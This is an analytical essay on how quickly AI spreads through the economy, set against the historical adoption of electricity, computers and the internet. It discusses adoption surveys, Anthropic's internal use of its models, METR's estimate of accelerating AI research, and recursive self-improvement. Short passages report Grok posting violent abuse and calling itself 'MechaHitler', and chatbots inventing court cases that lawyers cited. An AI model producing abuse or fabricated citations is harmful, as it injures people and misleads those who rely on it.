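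Narayanan's research group has tried to measure this gap between what AI can do and what people can rely on it to do. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, might succeed on 70 percent of a set of tasks. A firm can hand those tasks over if they are the same 70 percent every time, but if the agent fails unpredictably on 30 percent of attempts at any task, somebody has to check everything. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan reported that across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose steeply but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. The group's measure of reliability includes whether an agent notices its own mistakes and how much damage those mistakes do.

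The 2025 essay's main evidence on individual use is a survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The corresponding estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that workers produced about 25 percent more in each assisted hour. Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI may well have spread more slowly than the personal computer, measured by hours of use. These figures are from 2024, and use has grown since.

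Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, distinguishes deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which requires people to use it. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, but almost a year later fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day. Use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which picks the kind of model automatically. The example supports the claim that a good model does not by itself make a good product. It is weaker evidence that habits change slowly, because one software update removed most of the obstacle for everyone at once.

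Safety concerns slow the spread of AI further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues had earlier collected about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple methods that are decades old. Hospitals that did adopt a more complex tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, found that it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that somebody had already spotted the sepsis. Safety may not be the only reason simple methods persist, though, because complex models often predict human behaviour hardly any better, which leaves little reason to switch.

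Organisations and laws change slowest. Manufacturers took decades to rebuild their factories around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks of not modernising it.

### Why better models would not remove the later limits

On this view, many of the obstacles to AI's spread lie outside the AI system, so improving the system does not remove them. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster, but a clinical trial can need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. He also argues that because the obstacles are outside the models, people will gradually clear them over perhaps a couple of decades, even if models stop improving.

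Software engineering is a hard test for this claim, since AI is most advanced there, engineers adopted it very quickly and few regulations stand in the way. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI passes some threshold of ability. They divide the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and answering for the result. Narayanan puts the writing at perhaps a third of the work. If AI makes the writing s times faster and changes nothing else, then

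output per engineer = 1 / (2/3 + 1/(3s))

If writing code becomes 10 times faster, output rises by 43 percent. Even if writing code took no time, output would rise by only 50 percent.

This result assumes that AI doesn't speed up the other two thirds of the work. If AI also did half of that work ten times faster, output would rise to 2.5 times its old level. Testing and maintenance look like work that better models could take over. The claim is strongest for taking responsibility for the finished work, because a customer or a court wants a person or a company to answer for it.

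In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for attackers, who do not have to go through slow organisational change to cause harm. Slow diffusion therefore gives a hospital time to adjust its staffing, but no extra time to fix its computer security.

The other exception is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a reply to the 2025 essay, treats this as the main point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor do not, because they think a self-improving system would still face the outside obstacles, but they concede in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. By November 2026 they had made it a main subject of their research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a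 non-profit laboratory that will regularly test whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In its first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the agents wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor also now describe finding a bottleneck as the start of the analysis. For example, after identifying clinical trials as a bottleneck, one should ask how to make them faster.

### Ding on which countries benefit

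If spreading a technology is harder than inventing it, the country that invents it may not gain the most. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a book that influenced Narayanan and Kapoor. Ding thinks a nation's rise depends on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology through all its other industries, rather than on its lead in the newest industry, which historians often credit.

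In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals. The United States still became the leading economy, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use the new methods. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But the United States used computers in more of its economy, and its universities trained more people to program them.

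The book covers three industrial revolutions, a small number of cases for a general law, and the countries it compares differed in many other ways. In Comin and Hobijn's data, the technology also seems to matter more than the country for how long adoption takes to begin. Ding's argument is more plausible for depth of use, where national differences are large. Applying the same reasoning to AI, Narayanan rejects the idea that the first country to reach a laboratory milestone will get the economic rewards, because most of the gains depend on what happens afterwards.

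### Waiting for a better model

Fast progress in AI can be a reason to delay deploying it. A firm that rebuilds its customer service around today's model may find next year that a better model makes the work obsolete. Economists call the chance to invest later a "real option", which has a value that the firm gives up when it commits. Gaurav Tewari, an investor in AI companies, applies this idea in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models a firm that can deploy AI fully now, run a small pilot, or wait.

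In a simplified version of his example, with his numbers read as millions of dollars, full deployment costs $2 million and today's models would save the firm $0.8 million a year. Next year's models will be either 1.5 times as valuable as today's (a 70 percent chance) or 2.5 times (30 percent), which averages 1.8. The firm values a dollar next year at 95 cents today.

If the firm deploys now, it saves $0.8 million this year. Experience raises its basic yearly saving to $1 million, but the system it has installed captures only a fifth of the improvement in models:

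−2 + 0.8 + 0.95 × 1 × (1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = −0.098

It loses $98,000. Waiting gains it nothing, because even the better outcome next year would save 0.8 × 2.5 = $2 million, which equals the cost.

A pilot costs $0.12 million and saves nothing now, but the firm learns which tasks suit AI and how to check the results. That raises its basic yearly saving to $1.2 million. Next year it deploys if the better models arrive and otherwise stops, since 1.2 × 1.5 is less than 2:

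−0.12 + 0.95 × 0.3 × (1.2 × 2.5 − 2) = 0.165

The pilot is worth $165,000, so the firm should experiment now and decide later. Suppose instead that progress is faster, and next year's models will be 2 or 3 times as valuable.

| Choice | Slower progress | Faster progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy now, capturing 20% of later improvement | −$98,000 | −$3,000 |
| Deploy now, capturing 80% of later improvement | $358,000 | $738,000 |
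| Pilot | $165,000 | $602,000 |
| Wait | $0 | $114,000 |

Faster progress raises the value of every choice, but it raises the value of the pilot far more than the value of a deployment that is hard to upgrade. If the firm can upgrade easily, deploying now can be worth more than the pilot. At the slower rate of progress, this happens once the installed system captures about 55 percent of later improvement.

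Tewari calls his numbers illustrative, so the example shows that delay can be sensible but not that it is common. Nobody has measured how much of each new model's improvement an installed system captures. The share is probably large where a firm can switch its software to a newer model, and small where it has designed its data, checks and jobs around the weaknesses of one model. Tewari also notes that competition makes delay more expensive, because a rival may take the firm's customers in the meantime.

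The model also predicts that many firms will run pilots while few deploy AI fully. Survey results are easy to misread here, because firms running pilots count as adopters even though AI does little of their work, much as Iowa farmers counted as adopters when they planted a few acres of hybrid corn. The pattern could mean that AI disappoints or that firms are sensibly waiting. Such waiting is unlikely to last for decades, however. In another version of the model, firms deploy once AI passes a certain level of value, and faster improvement also brings it to that level sooner.

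### Which causes of the device delay apply to AI

| Cause of delay for connected devices | Equivalent for AI | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No home network, smartphone or cheap chip | Almost none, since users already have a computer or phone | Weak |
| Few other users, and rival standards | An assistant is useful to a single user | Weak |
| Little value for most objects | Results too unreliable for some tasks | Varies by task |
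| Buyers waiting for lower prices | Firms waiting for better models | Close for large projects |
| Work that firms had to reorganise | The same | Close |
| Missing rules and agreements | Unclear liability, and rules that forbid some uses | Close |

Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the 1990s, people who wanted the internet first had to buy an expensive computer, and they learned to use it while prices fell. A new AI capability needs no such purchase, so a company can release it to everybody on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. They point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

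That comparison understates the difference between AI and connected devices. Connected devices took a long time to start spreading, partly because the hardware and networks they needed were missing, whereas ChatGPT started spreading almost as soon as it was released. The history of devices is therefore a poor guide to how soon people will start using AI, but a better guide to how long AI will take to do much of their work.

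The need to reorganise work is the closest match between connected devices and AI. A rubbish bin that reports when it is full saves little while the lorries keep to fixed routes. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI often speeds up a step that earlier software had already made fast, and which was therefore not holding up the rest of the work. They add that in law, both sides may use AI to produce more documents without either gaining an advantage.

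Liability slows the adoption of AI much as missing agreements slowed that of emergency-call units in cars. A doctor who follows a chatbot's wrong diagnosis can face a malpractice claim. Most American doctors surveyed by their professional association used AI in some form, including to transcribe dictated notes, but only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 percent the year before. Clear rules can speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite small drones, whose use in the United States grew rapidly after the aviation regulator set rules for them in 2016.

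Value is the hardest cause to classify because it varies by task. An error in a first draft takes a minute to fix, but an error in a drug dose can kill someone, so the same model may be well worth using for one task and worthless for another. Televisions and refrigerators went online at very different rates for a similar reason. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect AI to affect different industries on different timescales.

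### Whether any evidence could refute the thesis

A critic can fairly object that the thesis seems to fit any outcome. Its supporters can attribute slow adoption to AI's limits, and can explain fast adoption by saying that firms have only reached the early stages and the hard part is still to come. Narayanan and Kapoor leave themselves open to this objection in the guide, where they write that disappointing models should not win people over to their view and a breakthrough should not put them off it. They describe the thesis as "almost tautological" to many readers, and say its core is an account of causes, not a forecast of particular effects.

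*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, similarly objects that although early effects may well be gradual, it does not follow that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. The same caution applies to the historian Lee Vinsel's observation, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), that people are taking up generative AI in the most ordinary way, since both sides would expect ordinary adoption in the first few years.

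Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they intend the claim to be weak, and that it is worth stating because believers in superintelligence deny it. They write that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale", and they are building tests to give early warning when agents become able to transform a field of work. But they add that passing such a test may not be enough to change the economy. The 2025 essay's most precise predictions are about what AI will be unable to do, such as forecast elections much better than trained people, so they do not test how fast AI spreads.

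Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of why AI will spread slowly may be impossible to refute, but their prediction that it will take decades can be tested. American manufacturers rebuilt their plants around electric motors only in the 1920s, about four decades after the first motors went into factories. If AI were doing half of all office work by the early 2030s, with firms, contracts and laws rearranged to match, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the speed. The evidence should appear first in software engineering. So far, engineers have adopted AI very quickly without the mass layoffs that many people predicted, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view on jobs but counts against their view of how fast people take up new tools.

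## The case that AI will not wait

A connected thermostat was little use until its owner had broadband, Wi-Fi and a smartphone. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, billions of people already had a phone or computer with a browser, and cloud companies had servers to rent. People had paid for all of this so they could search, shop and watch videos. A new user of ChatGPT only had to open a web page and type a question.

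The start lag for chatbots was therefore short. It was about two and a half years counting from GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in 2020, and almost zero counting from ChatGPT. Even the longer lag is half the shortest estimate for connected devices.

Heavier use does need new construction. GitHub, where many of the world's programmers store their code, recorded about a billion saved changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week and struggling to add capacity, according to *When AI builds itself*, by the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic also warns that spreading AI further may take more chips and electricity than now exist.

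### Alexander on who sets the pace

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters. His 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, sets out the views of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to sepsis predictors and criminal risk scores, which rarely use modern AI. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the tool to its records and train its staff. A doctor can instead type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask whether anything is missing. Alexander, a doctor, says he and a growing number of colleagues do this regularly, mostly without involving their institutions. He concludes that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that it matters little if the most careful ones hold back.

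He cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In a survey of programmers, 62 percent already used AI to help write code. In a survey of government employees, 51 percent used it daily or several times a week.

The figure for doctors is hard to reconcile with the survey by their professional association, in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. The two surveys used different questions and probably reached different kinds of doctor. Most of these figures also count light and heavy users alike, as Everett Rogers's category of "adopter" did.

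Alexander's most striking example is also his weakest. In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs at rates similar to those four popular chatbots recommended when people asked them how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI, and the resemblance does not prove that it did. His example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, is better evidence that people don't wait for AI to become reliable. In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. Its maker briefly took it down, and millions of people kept using it afterwards. But those people risked little, whereas a hospital that deployed such a system could face lawsuits.

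Alexander also disputes the use of working hours to measure how much AI matters. He writes that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one sitting. This is a fair point about influence, but it doesn't help much in predicting how soon AI will do most of the work in an office, which depends on hours.

People can use AI without their institution's approval for only some tasks. A doctor can ask a chatbot for advice without permission, but cannot let it order drugs or write in patients' records until the hospital, its software suppliers and its lawyers agree. Some lawyers have had to admit to a judge that they cited court cases a chatbot invented. Because the lawyer is responsible for the document, somebody has to check what the AI wrote, and that limits how much of the job AI can take over.

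Alexander is more persuasive on how long products take to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, which took two decades, as evidence that safety limits how fast AI can learn from the real world. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take twenty years. This comparison understates how much learning humans need, because a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see, move and predict other people. Still, an AI system that started with similar general knowledge would need far less practice on the road than the early systems did.

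### Letting AI do the integration work

Firms that want AI to do more than answer questions usually need to do other work first, such as linking it to their databases, tidying their records and writing tests that catch mistakes. In a factory in 1920, the equivalent work required architects and builders. Much of the work is now programming, which AI does well, so AI might do that part itself.

In Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, AI can "readily" perform a task only if firms could profitably do the necessary engineering and reorganisation within a year. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from readily performing 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to readily performing all of them. Designing interfaces and rearranging work are cognitive tasks too, so AI near the top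 of that range could do most of the integration itself.

Forecasters disagree about how much this would speed up diffusion. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list the speed of diffusion among the main points of disagreement. The review cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. According to the review, full automation also requires economic deployment.

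*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked when AI will be able to do every task and when it will be able to do every occupation. The forecasts were 69 years apart, although an AI that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so the gap shows how much wording affects such forecasts and is almost no evidence of how long deployment will take.

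Programming offers more direct evidence. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude ported its roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days. A person reading 300 lines an hour would need about 1,800 hours, or most of a working year, to read that many lines once.

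GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer did most of the work, backed by a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

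AI can also do maintenance that firms keep putting off. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work thought it would have taken a person four years.

These companies are unusually skilled at using AI, and they have an interest in showing what it can do. Anthropic owns Bun, and GitHub sells Copilot. Rewriting a program is also easier to check than most integration work, because engineers can run the old and new versions side by side and compare the results. A hospital that connects AI to its records has no finished version to compare with, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what the AI may do, which is not a programming problem.

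### Barriers that are not software

How much time AI can save by writing software depends on how many of the barriers are software. The earlier example of a technology with five missing complements gives a rough idea. Each took 10 years to arrive on average, and the wait for all five averaged 22.8 years. If AI cut the average wait for three of them to one year, the total would fall to about 15 years. Removing those three altogether would save almost nothing more, because the remaining two would still take

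10 × (1 + 1/2) = 15 years

Narayanan and Kapoor use air traffic control as an example of slow modernisation. AI could shorten the work of replacing its old software, but regulators would still have to make sure the new system was safe, and controllers would have to switch to it without stopping flights.

Some delays don't depend on engineering. Anthropic itself notes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward. However good the software is, a court, a legislature or an insurer has to decide who pays when an AI system's advice injures a patient. Physical work also needs machines that somebody must build, install and maintain.

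Alexander concedes that AI faces more barriers in factories, especially where it needs robots and new equipment, though he expects it to help with planning and paperwork. He also suggests that a superintelligent system could persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. That may be true, but it depends on superintelligence already existing, so it cannot show that AI will spread quickly before then.

Even software companies can be slowed by things other than software. As Anthropic's engineers produced more code with AI, human review became a bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude check every change first. In a test on past changes, this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of Anthropic's website.

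### AI developers as their own first users

Narayanan and Kapoor's stages describe how AI reaches the rest of the economy. A developer that uses its own models inside the company, known as internal deployment, can skip most of these stages. It needs no sales campaign, and it can use a model months before the public gets it. Alexander's case for fast change relies mainly on adoption by the AI laboratories, the government and the military. He thinks the laboratories face the fewest obstacles because they are lightly regulated and very good at using AI.

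At Anthropic, the share of new code written by Claude rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. Electric motors took more than four decades to reach a similar share of the power in American factories. Although one company using its own product is a much easier case than a whole country's factories, the change was both quick and extensive.

How much faster Anthropic works is less clear. By the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain. In March 2026 the median estimate among 130 research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks was also somewhat too high.

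Claude is much better at running experiments than at choosing them. In one test, Anthropic has every new Claude model try to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged the first copy's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the suggestion better only about 20 percent of the time.

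Some researchers think internal deployment could lead to recursive self-improvement. The usual objection is that AI could not make better chips fast enough to sustain this. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that better software alone could make AI much more capable on existing chips. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, reports in *When AI Builds AI* that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely highly automated AI research is. Some saw AI as just another software tool for researchers.

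### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The best outside evidence came in November 2026 from METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, staffing, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

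Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's analysis of scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimates that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

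The public could not have seen all of this from released models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.

METR's staff guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, and if the pace has doubled, AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. The staff were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not among the other causes. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of building a model.

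Readers cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

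Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. She has worked out how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the software. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, and that computing power still does. Doubling the total from two units to four means raising software's contribution from one to three:

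1 + 1 = 2 before, and 1 + 3 = 4 after

Software must then improve three times as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to contribute twice as much as computing power. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, then

rate of software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

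Without extra computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, because researchers use up the easy improvements first and then need more and more help to keep up the new pace.

Anthropic employees have informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which fits. The median answer in the company's March poll was 4 times, which fits less well, though staff were then using an earlier model. Her result also depends heavily on the square root. If labour matters more than experiments, a smaller gain per researcher would be enough.

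### What Anthropic's announcement rests on

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Under the version Anthropic has applied since July 2026, the pace must double, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" these conditions for the threshold to be met.

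On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first is about where the research is heading and the second is about a single model. But Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

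METR measured acceleration that had already happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic's public report in August had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra thinks they had by October.

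There is fairly good evidence that AI has sped up one company's research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. But METR is uncertain how benchmark scores relate to broader ability, and a hospital must still adopt a better model before its patients benefit.

Some effects of AI also reach people who have not adopted it. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software around the world. The owners of that software had flaws to fix whether or not they used AI, and fixing them quickly enough became the bottleneck.

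### Capability that builds up unused

If models keep improving while a barrier holds back their use, people will be able to do more with them when the barrier falls than they could have at the start. Anthropic says the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. The table shows how much longer those tasks would be by the time a barrier fell.

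| Barrier lasts | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3 times as long | 8 times as long |
| 2 years | 11 times as long | 64 times as long |
| 3 years | 35 times as long | 512 times as long |

These figures cover software tasks that AI completes successfully half the time, so they don't measure how much more useful it would be to a hospital or a bank. But they show why a wait of a few years matters more for AI than it did for X10, whose lamp modules did much the same job in 1999 as in 1979.

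Video consultations with doctors show how such a jump can happen. By 2019 most American patients had the phones and internet connections for them. But Medicare, the public insurer for older people, generally paid only if the patient lived in a rural area and went to a clinic to take the call. It lifted those limits in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The US health department counted about 840,000 remote Medicare visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020. The rule change was not the only cause, since the pandemic also gave patients a strong reason to avoid clinics. Use later fell but stayed well above its 2019 level.

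AI had a smaller jump of this kind when OpenAI's software began choosing "thinking" models for ChatGPT users.

A long wait does not always end in rapid adoption. Hybrid corn reached the Deep South late and still spread slowly there, because breeders had not developed good seed for the region while farmers waited. Electric motors did improve for decades before American factories made full use of them, but owners still needed most of the 1920s to put up new buildings.

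If the obstacle to AI in some job is a payment rule, a ban or a default setting, AI use could jump within months of its removal. If a firm must instead redesign its work, train its people and agree with its insurers on who is liable, better models would make the eventual change larger, but the firm would still have to take each of those steps.

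## What the adoption figures show so far

In the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs. By October, 24 percent of American businesses with employees used AI of some kind. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares these figures with the adoption of electricity, computers and the internet at the same age. The comparison depends heavily on which year is counted as the start of AI.

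### When the clock starts

Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang of micro1, a company that recruits people to train AI models, identify for each technology a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard (the version most users came to know). For computers they choose the microprocessor of 1971, the first ready-made home computers of 1977 and the IBM PC of 1981. For AI they choose AlexNet, which in 2012 beat rival programs at recognising objects in photographs; GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019; and ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

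These comparisons start from each technology's first usable product. Seven years after the first home computers, 25 percent of employed Americans used a computer at work, and the share did not reach 46 percent until 1993. Internet use at work rose from 16 percent in 1997 to 42 percent in 2001, six years after the internet opened to commerce. By this measure, AI is about level with the internet and far ahead of the computer.

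Moving the start date changes the result. The table shows how many years each technology took to reach 42 to 46 percent of American workers. Esposito and Zhang give no breakthrough date for the internet, so the internet's count starts in 1969, with the first ARPANET links.

| Clock starts at | AI | Computers | Internet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakthrough | 13.5 years (AlexNet) | 22 years (microprocessor) | 32 years (ARPANET) |
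| First usable product | 7 years (GPT-2) | 16 years (home computers) | 6 years (commercial opening) |
| Mass standard | 3.5 years (ChatGPT) | 12 years (IBM PC) | No agreed date |

AI is ahead of computers in every row, and it trails the internet only if GPT-2 counts as a product, by about a year. Comparisons that mix rows are misleading. Counting from AlexNet for AI but from 1995 for the internet makes AI look half as fast as the internet, while counting from ChatGPT for AI but from the microprocessor for computers makes AI look six times as fast as computers.

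ChatGPT has the best claim to be the first AI product. AlexNet could label pictures but not write text. GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs, but they soon drifted off topic, OpenAI at first withheld the full version, and hardly anyone outside research had a use for it. Like the connected toaster of 1990, it was a working example rather than a product. The comparable starting points are the home computers of 1977 and the commercial internet of 1995, which people bought and used. Measured from these first products, AI has taken 3.5 years to reach a level of adoption that took the internet six years and the computer 16. AI spread faster partly because people already had computers and networks, as Appel, McCrory and colleagues point out in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025).

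Nobody knows at what level AI use at work will stop growing, and it could be halfway there or most of the way. Internet use at work was 42 percent in 2001 and still 42 percent in 2003, because many jobs at the time did not involve sitting at a screen. AI use at work has also moved unevenly, from 33 percent in mid-2024 to 31 percent that November, 41 percent a year later and 45 percent now.

### Why estimates for firms range from a fifth to nine in ten

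Adoption figures vary much more for firms than for workers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a fortnightly survey of a representative sample of businesses. Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses for the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). The share of British businesses using AI doubled from 16 percent in a year, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026).

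Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) uses payment records rather than survey answers, because Ramp handles companies' cards and bills and can see who pays for AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys executives, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares their replies with other surveys. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey. The details of Ramp's and McKinsey's samples below come from *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

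| Source | Who is in the sample | What counts as adoption | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. Census Bureau, to 3 May 2026 | US firms of every size | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| UK government, January to April 2026 | UK businesses | Reported use of AI | 32% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US firms that pay through Ramp | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
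| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | US executives, with each firm counted by its staff | Any use of AI | 78% |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

The wording of the survey question alone can change the official figure by several percentage points. Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and the share saying yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025. In November the bureau began asking about "any business function", which includes work such as marketing and accounts, and the share was 17 percent. Allen shows that the share among manufacturers more than doubled when the question changed, although nothing had changed in the factories.

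Anyone who joins the two series will conclude that adoption grew more than sixfold in three years, from 3.7 to 24 percent. Growth within each series gives a better estimate:

(10 / 3.7) × (24 / 17) ≈ 3.8

Nearly fourfold growth in three years is still quick.

Large firms are also more likely to use AI. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, and less than 20 percent of these firms use AI. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37 percent use it. These larger firms make up 0.9 percent of the total but employ 56 percent of the workforce. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

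Jeffrey Allen, who wrote the Federal Reserve note, thinks differences in sampling explain much of the gap between the Census figure and the Atlanta Fed's 78 percent. The working paper suggests that firm size explains less than he thought, since weighting firms by number of employees closes only 14 of the 60 points. The other 46 must come from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen suggests that firms in the Census survey may report only substantial use because the survey asked a narrower question for years, while senior executives may feel pressure to say that they use AI. About a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know, but counting all of them as working for firms that use AI would not close the gap.

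Workers also use AI where firms don't report it. In November 2025, 41 percent of the American workforce used generative AI on the job, but firms employing only 32 percent of workers reported using any AI. This implies that at least 9 percent of workers, more than a fifth of the users, worked for employers that reported no use, though the estimate is rough because the business survey leaves out groups such as government employees. Britain has a similar gap. According to the law firm CMS, 55 percent of employees use AI for work or education, while 35 percent of companies use it.

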